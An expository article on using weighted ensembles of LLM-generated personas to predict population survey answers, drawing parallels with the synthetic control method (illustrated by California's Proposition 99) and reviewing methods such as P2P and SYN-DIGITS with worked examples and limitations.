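# Weighted persona ensembles as stand-ins for human populations: lessons from the synthetic control method

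## How synthetic control works and how weighted personas resemble it

A persona ensemble is a group of imagined survey respondents whose combined answers stand in for those of a real population. Each *persona* is a description, perhaps of someone's age, work and political outlook, that a researcher gives to a large language model so that it answers questions as that kind of person might. The researcher chooses a weight for each persona so that the group's combined answers reproduce known survey results, then uses the same weights to predict how the population would answer a new question.

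For more than twenty years, economists have used a procedure with the same structure, called synthetic control, to build a stand-in for one region or country from a weighted average of others. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, count more than 5,000 uses of it in the research literature. Econometricians have learned a good deal about how weighted stand-ins go wrong, which makes synthetic control a useful guide to weighted personas.

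The appeal of artificial respondents is mostly practical. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes the promise as answers within minutes, at a fraction of the cost of fieldwork, for populations that are hard or expensive to reach. Researchers can also pilot a questionnaire cheaply on artificial respondents and find the confusing items before paying for interviews. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm with many possible product changes and little or no customer feedback on any of them. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026) spent about 80 US cents per survey running their personas on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They connect the work to pluralistic alignment, the aim of having AI systems reflect a spectrum of human values instead of a single ideal. A proxy population that preserved people's disagreements could supply feedback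 reflecting that spectrum, which a single "average" respondent could not.

### A stand-in for California

In November 1988 California's voters passed Proposition 99, which took effect the following January. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, earmarked the revenue for health and anti-smoking budgets, and paid for media campaigns. Cigarette sales fell afterwards, but they had already been falling in California and in the rest of the country, so the drop alone is weak evidence of the law's effect. Measuring that effect requires knowing how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without the law, which nobody can observe.

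Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, estimated the missing figure from other states. They called the candidate states the *donor pool*. A state that had brought in a similar policy could not show what happens without one, so they removed Massachusetts, Arizona, Oregon and Florida, which started tobacco programmes between 1989 and 2000. They also removed seven states that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, along with the District of Columbia. That left 38 donors. The comparison rests on the *pre-period*, the 19 years before the law, from 1970 to 1988.

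The population-weighted average of the 38 states matches California poorly. In 1988 it was 114.2 packs per person, against 90.1 in California. So the three authors searched for a mixture of states that came closer. The best one gave Utah a weight of 0.334, Nevada 0.234, Montana 0.199, Colorado 0.164, Connecticut 0.069, and the other 33 states zero. Sales in this synthetic California were 120.4 packs per person in 1980 and 91.6 in 1988, compared with 120.2 and 90.1 in the real state.

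After 1988, sales in the synthetic state kept drifting down at their old pace, while sales in the real one dropped sharply. The gap between them is the estimated effect of the law. It averaged almost 20 packs per person a year from 1989 to 2000, a decline of about a quarter, and reached about 26 packs by 2000.

That estimate depends a good deal on the comparison group. An earlier regression study by Fichtenberg and Glantz compared California with the rest of the country and found a reduction of about 14 packs by 1997. Synthetic control gives 24 for the same year. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of the difference to states such as Massachusetts and Florida, which the regression kept in the comparison group even after they passed their own tobacco laws.

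### Finding the weights

Number California 1 and the donor states from 2 upwards. Write Xₕⱼ for the value of characteristic *h* in state *j*. In this case the characteristics were the price of cigarettes, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The weights wⱼ solve this problem:

minimise Σₕ vₕ (Xₕ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)²

subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 for every donor, and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

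The term in brackets is the mismatch between California and the mixture on one characteristic. The constant vₕ sets how much that mismatch counts, and the authors chose these constants so that the mixture tracked California's actual sales as closely as possible before the law. Income got a tiny constant because it added little predictive power beyond the other characteristics. As a result, synthetic California is roughly a fifth poorer than the real one, but its cigarette sales before the law still match.

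Weights that are never negative and sum to one are called *convex*, and they keep the mixture within the range of the donors. The set of all mixtures they can produce is the *convex hull* of the pool, and some targets lie outside it. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person of any state in the pool in every year before 1988, so no weighted average of other states can reproduce its sales. A regression would still produce an estimate for New Hampshire by extrapolating. With convex weights, the problem is visible as a poor fit, and Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method then.

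The fitting uses only data from before the law, so a researcher can choose the weights before seeing the outcome they will be used to judge. This removes one temptation to tinker with them.

### Why a long match says something about unmeasured traits

Tracking past sales would be of little interest if there were no reason to expect the match to continue. The reason Abadie and colleagues give is a factor model of how sales would come about without the law:

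Yⱼₜ = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Here Yⱼₜ is sales in state *j* in year *t*, and δₜ is a change in sales shared by all states, such as a federal health warning might cause. Zⱼ is the state's measured traits, and μⱼ is its unmeasured traits, such as religious disapproval of tobacco. θₜ and λₜ are how strongly the measured and unmeasured traits, respectively, affect sales in a given year, and εⱼₜ is temporary noise. So outcomes are mostly shared time effects multiplied by each unit's traits. A trait may affect sales more in 1985 than in 1975, but within any one year it has the same effect in every state.

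If a mixture had the same measured and unmeasured traits as California, it would have the same expected sales every year, however the time effects changed. Researchers can check the measured traits directly, but their only evidence about the unmeasured ones is the record of past sales, so the length of the pre-period matters.

Suppose synthetic California were more religious than the real one, which is plausible because Utah supplies a third of it. In each year of the pre-period, the two would then differ in sales by the difference in religiosity times that year's λₜ, plus noise. The noise would have to roughly cancel the religiosity effect every year to hide it. That could happen by luck over two or three years, but it is hard to believe over nineteen. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that when the pre-period is short and the noise large, a mixture can fit the past closely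 even if its unmeasured traits are wrong. The 2010 paper gives a formal version of the argument, an upper limit on the average error that shrinks with more pre-period years and rises with more unmeasured traits or more donors.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, a trait must have affected past outcomes to be reflected in them. If a trait began to influence smoking only in 1995, nineteen years of close tracking through 1988 would not reveal it. Second, the limit on the error holds only if the mixture fits, and adding more years does not fix a bad fit. Third, the model assumes that outcomes are linear in the traits. Where the relationship is nonlinear, averaging very unlike units can produce interpolation bias, even with a perfect match on every average. Scott Cunningham's textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* calls a long pre-period "imperfect but powerful" evidence, which seems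 about right.

### From states to personas

For a survey question, the goal is to reproduce the population's *response distribution*, the share of people choosing each option. A language model given a persona also produces a distribution, which a researcher can get by asking the question many times and counting the answers, or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the options. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) uses the probabilities. To simulate Moldova, for instance, it samples Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, turns their answers into personas, and averages the model's probabilities across the personas. The general practice is called silicon sampling, and in its basic form every persona counts equally.

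Weighting changes that last step. The researcher collects *calibration questions*, to which the human answers are known, and looks for the mixture of personas that comes nearest to all of them. Write P(q) for the population's response distribution on question *q*, pᵢ(q) for that of persona *i*, and D for some measure of distance between two distributions. The problem is then to

minimise Σ D( P(q), Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(q) )², summed over the calibration questions *q*

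subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 for every persona, and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

This is the fitting problem in Fan and colleagues without their refinements, and it has almost the same form as the California problem. The researcher then uses the fitted weights to combine the personas' answers to the *target question*, the new question whose human answers the researcher wants to predict.

| Synthetic control | Persona ensemble |
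|---|---|
| Treated unit (California) | Population of interest |
| Donor pool (38 other states) | Candidate personas |
| Pre-period (1970 to 1988) | Calibration questions |
| Period after the law | Target question |
| Outcome (packs per person) | Response distribution |
| Convex weights on states | Convex weights on personas |

One of the models that Fan and colleagues consider resembles the factor model, with questions in place of years. It makes a person's expected answer the product of that person's traits and the question's features. Answers about gun laws depend on political outlook, for example, while answers about pensions depend more on age and income. If an ensemble matches the population across many questions that draw on different traits, it probably has those traits in about the right amounts, just as a match over nineteen years is better evidence than a match over two. But if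 no calibration question touches on religion, religion is like the dormant trait in synthetic control, and a good fit does not show that the ensemble will match the population on a target question about school prayer.

In an example with two personas, the model answers yes to two calibration questions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 as persona P, and 0.1 and 0.2 as persona R. In the population, 60% say yes to the first question and 45% to the second. Let *w* be the weight on P. Matching the population on the first question requires 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.6, so P gets a weight of 0.625 and R gets 0.375. The second question serves as a check, and these weights match it exactly: 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.45. If the model answers yes to the target question with probability 0.8 as P and 0.4 as R, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.375, or 65%, compared with 60% under equal weights.

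The convex hull matters here as it did for New Hampshire. If 95% of the population had said yes to the first question, no weights on these two personas could have matched that share.

### Where the likeness fails

Abadie and colleagues had 38 donors because the number of American states is limited, but personas have no such limit. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, a collection in which attributes such as age, education and occupation follow official national statistics and a language model writes the life stories. None of its records belongs to a real person. Wang and colleagues have a model generate personas on demand and steer the process towards descriptions that produce varied answers.

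The supply of personas is unlimited, so a researcher who finds an opinion missing from the pool can try to write a persona that holds it. But this also makes a good fit weaker evidence. Abadie warns that a larger donor pool makes it easier to fit the pre-period even when the underlying traits differ, and Wang and colleagues allowed up to 300 personas for surveys of 67 to 139 questions.

Personas are also less separate from one another than states are. All the personas in a pool may come from one language model, in which case they share its tendencies. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built 2,414 personas from real World Values Survey respondents and ran each as an independent agent. The personas' answers were concentrated on a single default option far more than the human answers were.

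Convex weights cannot remove an error that every persona shares. If every persona overstates the yes vote by ten points, any weighted average of them does too, because the weights sum to one. In the California model, the shared movement δₜ drops out of the comparison because it affects California as much as the donor states. A language model's shared error affects only the personas and not the real population, so it remains in the comparison.

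Synthetic control relies on data ordered in time, an order that survey questions lack. A researcher can at least ask whether smoking behaviour changed slowly enough for the years before 1988 to be a guide to the years after. In a survey, the researcher chooses which questions to calibrate on and which to predict, and the target question may be nearly identical to a calibration question or have almost nothing to do with any of them. However, any question with known answers can serve as the target, so a researcher can test the prediction many times.

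Finally, a persona ensemble in this basic use does not estimate a causal effect. In the California study, the gap between the real and synthetic state was the estimated effect of Proposition 99, but the gap between real and predicted survey answers is just error. Fan and colleagues say explicitly that they use the methods of synthetic control to transfer structure from AI-generated answers to human ones, not to estimate causal effects. An ensemble's predictions are also easier to check, because a survey can supply the real answers, whereas no one can observe California in 1995 without Proposition 99.

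### The composition gap and the response gap

A weighted ensemble can miss the population for two reasons that call for different remedies. The pool may hold the wrong proportions of types of people, which is a *composition gap*. Or a persona may not answer as real people of its type would, which is a *response gap*. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, call these "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT", and they split the total error accordingly. Let p(x) be the share of type *x* in the population and s(x) its share in the synthetic panel. Let m(x) be the average answer of real people of that type and a(x) the average answer of the matching personas. Then, leaving sampling noise aside:

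true average − panel average = Σₓ [p(x) − s(x)] m(x) + Σₓ s(x) [m(x) − a(x)]

The first sum is the composition gap and the second is the response gap. Their example is a company forecasting demand for a household product. If the panel contains too many young urban shoppers, the company can give them less weight. If the model also overestimates how keen those shoppers are to buy, changing the weights does not correct that error. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes the same point about official statistics, where a panel could match the population exactly on sex, age and region and still give biased estimates if the answers within each group differed from those of real people.

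The two gaps can also partly cancel each other, so fixing only the composition can make the forecast worse. In the P and R example, suppose the population is really 62.5% people like P and 37.5% people like R. Persona P says yes to the target question with probability 0.8, but only 60% of real people like P say yes. Persona R is accurate at 40%. The true figure is then 52.5%. Equal weights predict 60%, which is 7.5 points too high, while the correct weights predict 65%, which is 12.5 points too high.

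The size of response gaps depends on the model and the question. Tigre and Souto cite work by Brand and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 overstated, by about threefold, what people would pay for a projector built into a laptop. Fine-tuning (further training) on human data reduced the error substantially, and GPT-4o's estimates were close to the human ones.

In a broader and more recent study, Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas, each from one respondent in the European Social Survey, and compared the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini on 15 attitude questions with those of the respondents themselves. The models' answers depended far more on a person's attributes than the respondents' answers did. Measured against the spread of the human answers, these attributes accounted for 62% of the variation with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini, compared with 19% among the humans.

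That result needs careful interpretation, because an ensemble doesn't have to predict individuals correctly. The synthetic answers correlated only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the particular person behind each persona, but 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for that person's profile. The second pair of correlations matters more for predicting a whole population, and it is fairly encouraging. However, each model also shifted its answers by its own amount, and exaggerated some differences between personas while muting others. These are response gaps in the averages, so they carry over to an ensemble.

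A good fit on the calibration questions does not rule out such errors, because the weights can compensate for them. Suppose the population is half people like P and half people like R. On the two calibration questions, real people like P say yes 95% and 65% of the time, and real people like R say yes 25% of the time on both. The population totals are still 60% and 45%, so the fitting procedure returns the same weights, 0.625 for P and 0.375 for R. These weights fit the totals perfectly but give the wrong composition, because both personas say yes less often than the people they represent and the extra weight on P makes up the difference.

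Whether this does harm depends on how the personas err on the target question. Suppose the fitted weights predict a 65% yes vote there and the true proportions would give 60%. If the personas understate the yes vote again and the truth is 70%, the fitted weights are closer. If the personas overstate it and the truth is 50%, the fitted weights are off by 15 points instead of 10.

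## The case that a weighted ensemble can reconstruct a population's preferences

Fitted weights can match a population's totals even when no persona answers like the people it stands for. Wang and colleagues base the case for their method, P2P, on this. They want a set of personas whose weighted answers add up to the population's answers. No persona has to resemble anybody, so they don't try to make an artificial twin of each real person.

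### Preferences known only through answers

The argument starts from revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Economists can't observe a preference directly, but they can infer one from a choice, such as a shopper buying tea when coffee costs the same. Wang and colleagues treat both people and language models this way. A person has some hidden preference *p*, and a survey turns it into a list of answers, h(p). A persona prompt puts the model into some hidden state p̂, which can be observed only through the model's list of answers, f(p̂). The two lists have to agree, even if the hidden states behind them are nothing alike.

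Samuelson's theory of revealed preference concerns actual choices and requires them to be consistent with one another. P2P uses survey answers, which are what people say they prefer, and none of its results assume that respondents are rational or consistent. The theory therefore gives P2P a way to set up the problem, but no reason to think that people would act as they answer.

A population's answers are the average of its members' answers, weighted by how many people hold each preference. Let h(P) be the set of all answer lists that people could give, f(P̂) the set of all lists the model could give under some prompt, and conv the convex hull. Wang and colleagues call a population's preferences "revealed-learnable" if

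conv(h(P)) ⊂ conv(f(P̂))

Every possible mixture of people must give the same answers as some mixture of personas. They prove that it is enough to check this for individuals, because combining mixtures of personas gives another mixture of personas. Suppose Ann's answers equal 70% of persona A's plus 30% of persona B's, and Ben's answers equal persona B's. A population made up half of Anns and half of Bens then answers like a mixture of 35% A and 65% B.

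A population's answers can lie outside the convex hull of the personas' answers, just as New Hampshire's cigarette sales lay outside the hull of other states' sales. This can happen, for instance, when no prompt gets the model to express a view that many people hold.

### Why a mixture can succeed where single personas fail

The simplest alternative is a representative agent, one prompt whose answers match the whole population's. Wang and colleagues prove that every population has such a prompt exactly when any weighted average of the answer lists the model can produce is also a list it can produce from one prompt. They suspect that a language model is more likely than people to meet this condition because it is easy to steer.

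They tested the idea themselves by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer a survey on trust in science as an average American adult, putting each question to it 300 times. It gave nearly the same answer every time. Its mean squared error was 0.0918, so its estimate of the share choosing each option was typically off by about 30 percentage points. A plain request for the average person can therefore be far off, though a test of one prompt can't rule out better results from better prompting or fine-tuning.

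The other alternative is demographic conditioning, which builds a persona to match each real person or type of person. This needs an accurate persona for everyone, and a model may be unable to play some of them. For example, suppose half the public wants both stricter gun laws and lower taxes, and the other half wants neither, but the model can only play partisans who want one and reject the other. Either kind of partisan would get one of each real person's two answers wrong. An ensemble split evenly between the two kinds would still give the correct level of support for each policy, 50%.

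The example also shows that the formal definition requires more than an ensemble needs. If a person gives one definite answer to each question, a mixture can match that person only if every persona in it gives those same answers, because one persona that answered differently would bring some share below 100%. For people with definite answers, learnability therefore means having an exact persona for each of them, which demographic conditioning already required. An ensemble helps because a researcher usually cares about one population, and only that population's totals have to lie inside the hull. As with the partisans, the totals can lie inside it even when no individual's answers do.

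Many different ensembles can produce the same totals, so the weights are a poor guide to what kinds of people make up the public. But this helps Wang and colleagues, because they can use any adequate set of personas, which they call a *functional basis*. Each persona is a function that takes a question and returns an answer. The population is another such function, to be built as a weighted sum of the personas, much as simple sound waves can be added to make a complicated one. The personas must vary, because if they all give the same answer to a question, an ensemble whose weights sum to one will give that answer too.

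### Generating personas that disagree

P2P randomly splits a survey's questions into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test. The first stage builds the pool of personas using only the wording of the training questions, not the human answers.

The program builds each persona from an *attribute bank*, a catalogue of characteristics that might affect how someone answers. Some are demographic, such as race or urban residence. Others belong to subject areas such as economics and politics, or come from psychological frameworks such as the Big Five personality traits. A language model also reads the training questions and adds attributes suited to the survey, such as "trust in government". The program draws up to ten attributes for each persona, and another model call gives each attribute a value and writes a one- or two-sentence description of the persona. The model then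 answers every training question as that persona, choosing one option and giving no reasoning.

P2P measures the variety of the answers to a question by their normalised entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ K

Here K is the number of options and pₖ is the share of personas choosing option *k*. H is 0 if all the personas choose the same option and 1 if they spread evenly over all the options. If they split evenly between two of four options, H is 0.5.

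The program uses entropy to decide what sort of persona to make next. For each subject area in the bank, it computes

V = Σᵢ Hᵢ(area) / Hᵢ(whole pool), summed over the training questions *i*

If the personas built from political attributes have an entropy of 0.6 on a question where the whole pool has an entropy of 0.3, that question adds 2 to the score for politics. A question on which both have an entropy of 0.8 adds only 1. An area therefore scores well when its personas disagree with one another on questions where the rest of the pool does not. The program turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next batch of personas, so high-scoring areas supply more of the batch while the others still supply some.

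Answers to a few questions may still be uniform, so P2P uses *question patching*. At each of five update steps, it finds the three questions whose answers have the lowest entropy and devotes 75% of the new personas to them, using attributes that a language model proposes for each question separately. If a question is repeatedly among the three, P2P combines its attributes with those of the best-scoring area.

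The evidence makes it hard to judge how much patching helps. On the trust-in-science survey, switching off patching raised the error from 0.009 to 0.011, and removing the attributes learned from the survey as well raised it to 0.013. But the complete system scored 0.011 on the same survey in the main experiment, so the increase from switching off patching is no bigger than the difference between two measurements of the complete system.

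The reason for maximising entropy, even though the public does agree about some things, is that the second stage can discard unwanted variety but cannot add variety that is missing. Wang and colleagues' simulations support this, since too little variety did far more damage than too much.

### Choosing and weighting the personas

Human answers come in at the second stage. Let rᵢₖ be the share of people choosing option *k* of question *i*, and let dⱼᵢₖ be 1 if persona *j* chose that option and 0 otherwise. The weights minimise

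Σᵢ Σₖ (rᵢₖ − Σⱼ wⱼdⱼᵢₖ)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first part is the mismatch between the ensemble and the public, as in the California problem. The second is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight. Each extra bit of weight adds the same amount to the penalty however small the weight already is, so a persona that barely improves the fit ends up with a weight of exactly zero. (A penalty on squared weights would shrink them all but eliminate almost none, because the square of a tiny number is negligible.) Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. P2P chooses α by cross-validation, fitting the weights on some of the calibration questions, predicting the others, and keeping the α that predicts best.

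The predicted shares for a question must also add up to one. Since each persona chooses exactly one option, this means the weights must sum to one, which P2P enforces approximately through a further penalty. Unlike synthetic control, the formula does not require the weights to be non-negative.

Using fewer personas reduces the risk of overfitting. The trust-in-science survey has 129 questions, which make 517 question-option pairs, and about 440 of those are available for fitting. With 300 candidate personas, an unpenalised regression could fit a lot of noise. In one run on this survey, the lasso kept 58 of the 300. The elastic net, a variant that adds a squared penalty, kept 107 and predicted about equally well. A smaller ensemble also needs fewer queries when it is used later.

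### Fourteen American surveys

The main test used the American Trends Panel, a nationally representative survey that the Pew Research Center runs in waves. Wang and colleagues took 14 waves, on subjects from guns to family life, and ran the test three times on Gemini 2.0 Flash with at most 300 personas.

The paper compares P2P with two other ways of filling the pool. The first prompts the model to write a diverse set of people, given only the survey's topic. The second draws at random from 1,000 profiles based on US census data. Both pools then go through the same regression as P2P's, so the comparison isolates the effect of the personas from that of the weighting. This makes it a much fairer test than a comparison with unweighted personas would have been.

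On the held-out questions, P2P had an average mean squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.025 for the topic-only pool and 0.029 for the census pool. It beat both in all 14 waves, with an error on average 41% lower than that of the better of the two. Its pool was also more varied, with an average entropy of 0.53, compared with 0.45 and 0.43.

The square root of 0.014 is 0.118, so P2P typically missed the share choosing an option by about 12 percentage points. The rival methods missed by about 16 and 17. P2P's error ranged from about 9 points on misinformation and on global affairs to 15 on automation. Suppose that 50%, 30% and 20% of the public choose the three options in a question. A prediction of 35%, 44% and 21% has an error of 12 points and gets the most popular answer wrong. A flat guess of one third for each option would score nearly as well, though it would do much worse if 90% of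 the public chose the same option. An average error of 12 points is good enough to rank some questions by how much support they attract, but far from good enough to replace a poll.

Wang and colleagues also tried a regression in which the personas accounted only for departures from an even split among the options. This reduced the average error over the 14 waves from 0.0142 to 0.0130, so some of the error probably came from original predictions that were too lopsided.

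The trust-in-science survey, wave 42 of the panel, allows a closer comparison because several other approaches were also tried on it. The figures below come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method on wave 42 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Fitted to human answers? | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent answering as an average American | No | 0.092 | 30 points |
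| P2P's personas, simple average | No | 0.033 | 18 points |
| Census personas, fitted weights | Yes | 0.036 | 19 points |
| Topic-only personas, fitted weights | Yes | 0.029 | 17 points |
| P2P's personas, fitted weights | Yes | 0.009 to 0.011 | 9 to 10 points |

Replacing one average American persona with a varied set of personas removes well over half of the squared error without using any human answers. Fitting the weights then removes about three quarters of what remains, reducing it from 0.0332 to 0.0087. But fitted weights do little for a poor pool. The census personas with fitted weights did slightly worse than P2P's personas without them. This is the best evidence that an ensemble needs variety in its answers more than it needs demographic accuracy. However, it comes from wave 42, a favourable case where P2P had its largest lead over the other pools. P2P also had an advantage besides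 variety, because it generated its personas with access to the training questions.

P2P costs about ten cents more per survey than the topic-only pool and well under the census pool's $1.30, and a typical run takes 26 minutes. The method also worked on a different survey programme, the World Values Survey. Again with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the error was 0.015 for the United States and 0.014 for Great Britain, but higher for Hong Kong, at 0.024.

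These results suggest a modest use for P2P even if it isn't accurate enough to replace a survey. It needs no personal data and no fine-tuning, so its score shows how much of a population's answers a researcher can recover without either. Wang and colleagues propose it as a benchmark that a method should beat if it needs detailed profiles of real people or a costly training run.

They also suggest filling gaps in old surveys, a use they themselves compare to synthetic control. If a survey introduced a question only recently, the personas can be fitted to the questions that the old and new waves share, then used to estimate how people would have answered the new question years ago. To test this on the World Values Survey, they hid some answers from the older of two waves. The baseline assumed that opinion had not changed and used the later wave's answers for the earlier one. With 72 shared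 questions, a version of P2P fitted to the changes between waves had a mean squared error 12% lower than the baseline on the test questions. That gain is small, but the baseline already uses real answers from the later wave.

### Weights that depend on the question

P2P uses one set of weights for a whole survey. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, let the weights vary with the task. Their model gives the probability of a response *y* to a context *x*, such as the title of a film, as

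p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) p(y | persona *k*, x)

A small neural network, the *gate*, sets the weights πₖ(x). It converts the context and each persona into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives more weight to personas close to the context. For example, critics may write a larger share of the reviews for an art-house film than for an action film. The gate also picks a real human text, an *exemplar*, to show the model along with the persona. Training adjusts the gate to make the texts people wrote as probable as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

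Bui and colleagues tested this on news articles, film reviews and restaurant reviews, using 100 personas, 1,000 exemplars and Llama3-8B. They measured how closely the generated texts matched human ones in meaning and spread using FID, a distance for which lower is better. Their method improved on the best rival method by 58.8% on average. A gate trained with Llama performed even better when they swapped in Gemma2-9B.

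Most of the method's improvement came from the human-written exemplars, and well-chosen personas added a smaller gain. On news articles, the full method had an FID of 0.95. Without the exemplars, the FID rose to 3.69, slightly worse than the 3.54 that the same Llama model got from a plain prompt with no persona. With the exemplars kept but the personas replaced by generic ones written by GPT-4, it was 1.67.

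Whether weights should change from question to question is also less clear for surveys. People choose which films to review, so the mix of reviewers differs between films, but in an opinion survey the same people answer every question. If an ensemble needs different weights for each question, the weights are probably compensating for personas that answer wrongly, which is the response gap.

### Matching personas to psychological data

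Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) implement P2P's two stages differently in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*. They used Llama-3.3-70B to write a pool of more than 160,000 personas from the posts of real users on Reddit, Twitter and blogs. To choose among them, they had each persona fill in a Big Five personality questionnaire and compared the results with those of about a million people in 223 countries and regions.

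The selection has two steps. The first estimates how common each persona's pattern of answers is among humans and in the pool, then keeps the 70% of personas with the highest ratio of human to pool frequency. This ratio is high for kinds of people the pool has too few of. The second step uses optimal transport, a technique for pairing up two distributions, to match personas with real people so that the total squared difference between their answers is as small as possible. Personas whose answers closely match those of real people are more likely to be drawn for the final 5,000.

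Unlike P2P, this requires individuals' answers as well as the totals. It can therefore account for how each person's answers relate to one another, which totals do not show.

On the personality questionnaire used for selection, the selected personas' answers had an average discrepancy from human answers of 0.186, across four measures and three models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B and Phi-4). A random 5,000 personas from the same pool had 0.263, so selection cut the discrepancy by 29%. On three psychological questionnaires not used for selection, the selected personas had 0.226 and the random ones 0.239, a cut of only 5%. The best existing persona collection had 0.337 on those three, so the random draw achieved almost nine tenths of the selected personas' improvement over it.

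This fits P2P's results, where a good pool helped at least as much as good weights. It is less encouraging about reweighting, because Hu and colleagues matched their personas to a very large body of human data and most of the gain still disappeared when the questions changed.

### What the P2P authors concede

Wang and colleagues claim that P2P can predict answers to unseen questions within a survey. They do not claim that an ensemble fitted to one survey will work on another, or that it can predict answers on topics the calibration questions did not cover. They tested transfer to a new topic, with fair results, but treat this as a stress test and say that such transfer is not guaranteed.

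They also warn that an ensemble goes out of date, because its weights are fitted to opinions at one moment and opinions change. They recommend refitting the weights regularly to newer human answers, perhaps from a shorter and cheaper survey. That weakens the economic case somewhat, since the ensemble then saves only some of the fieldwork.

Another limitation is that P2P counts each answer option as a separate observation. A question with ten options counts as ten observations and a yes-or-no question as two, so the fit gives more weight to questions with more options. Weighting every question equally made little difference on wave 42, but it could matter more in a survey with a more uneven mix of the two kinds. P2P also handles only multiple-choice questions, and there is no obvious way to average 58 written opinions into one.

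The ensemble may learn quirks of how a survey is written and miss the attitudes behind the answers. Wang and colleagues tested 14 waves and a second survey programme partly to guard against this, but they accept that these tests do not rule it out. They also do not think the ensemble should replace real people in critical policymaking.

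## The case for transferring relations between questions

A persona ensemble that fits the calibration questions will still predict answers to the target question poorly if that question relates to the others differently among personas than among people. Fan and colleagues build their method, SYN-DIGITS, around this point. They argue that personas can answer wrongly and still be useful, as long as their answers relate to one another much as human answers do. For instance, the personas may be wrong about which people like westerns but right that people who like westerns tend to like war films.

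SYN-DIGITS has one version for researchers who know how each person answered the calibration questions, and another for those who know only the totals, as users of P2P do. The argument is clearest in the first version.

### Learning a rule from personas and applying it to people

Suppose a firm has asked its customers many questions but never the target question. It builds a persona of each customer from that customer's data, such as past ratings or demographic details. Fan and colleagues call such a persona a *digital twin*. The twins can answer every question, including the target. The firm then has two tables, one for people and one for twins, each with a row for each customer and a column for each question. The only empty column is the one for the target question in the human table.

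The obvious way to fill that column is to copy in the twins' answers. SYN-DIGITS instead uses the twins' table to learn how the target answer depends on the calibration answers, then applies that rule to the human table. The version that works best uses ridge regression. Write xᵢⱼ for the answer of person *i*'s twin to calibration question *j*, tᵢ for the twin's answer to the target question, and yᵢⱼ for the real person's answer to question *j*. With *n* twins, the weights βⱼ minimise

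(1/n) Σᵢ (tᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

and the prediction for person *i* is Σⱼ βⱼyᵢⱼ

The first part is the rule's error on the twins. The second is a penalty on large weights, with strength λ, which makes the rule less likely to rely on chance patterns. Before fitting, the method centres and rescales each column, separately for twins and people, so that each answer is measured relative to the group's average for that question. Afterwards it converts the predictions back to the original scale using the twins' average and spread on the target question, because no human figures are available.

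Leaving the rescaling aside, suppose the twins' support for a carbon tax is always the average of their support for a petrol tax and for recycling rules. Ann's twin gives 5 and 3 on a five-point scale, so it gives 4 on the carbon tax. Ann gave 2 and 4, so the rule predicts 3 for her. The twin was wrong about Ann on both calibration questions, but these errors don't affect the prediction, which uses only the rule and Ann's own answers.

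This approach puts weights on questions, whereas synthetic control puts them on units. *Incentive-Aware Synthetic Control*, a 2023 paper, calls the first horizontal regression and the second vertical regression. In the California study, horizontal regression would use data from the other states to estimate how sales in 1995 depended on sales from 1970 to 1988, then apply that relation to California's earlier sales.

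### When the rule carries over

Let M be the table of people's expected answers, meaning the average answer each person would give if a researcher could ask the same question afresh many times. Let M̃ be the same table for the twins. Fan and colleagues show that the rule can carry over if

row(M) ⊆ row(M̃)

The row space of a table, written row( ), is the set of all answer patterns that one can make by scaling its rows and adding them together. The condition therefore requires each person's answers to be a combination of the twins' answers, but no twin has to answer like its human counterpart. Equivalently, any exact linear relation between questions that holds for all the twins must also hold for all the people.

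The condition requires twins to vary in every way that people do, but allows them to vary in other ways too. Suppose every twin's view on abortion follows from its view on guns. A regression on the twins may then predict abortion views from gun views, and this rule will fail for people who combine the two views differently.

Econometricians use similar conditions. *Synthetic Interventions* (2020) relies on one that lets a researcher learn weights from outcomes without a policy and apply them to outcomes with it, even though the two sets of outcomes follow different distributions.

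SYN-DIGITS also requires the prediction to draw on many questions. With *m* calibration questions, the square root of Σⱼ βⱼ² must be no larger than roughly 1/√m. This matters because each person answers each question only once, and a single answer partly reflects mood or a careless click. If one question has a weight of 1, all of its random error enters the prediction, whereas if 100 questions have weights of 0.01 each, their independent errors mostly cancel and the error in the prediction is a tenth as large. A calibration question almost identical to the target would still help in practice, but it could not reduce the error to zero by itself.

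When both conditions hold, the error shrinks towards zero as the numbers of people, questions and repeated twin answers grow, provided the number of questions does not grow too fast. Real twins won't satisfy the row-space condition exactly, so the general theorem adds terms for the parts of the human and twin answers that lie outside their shared patterns. More data does not shrink those terms.

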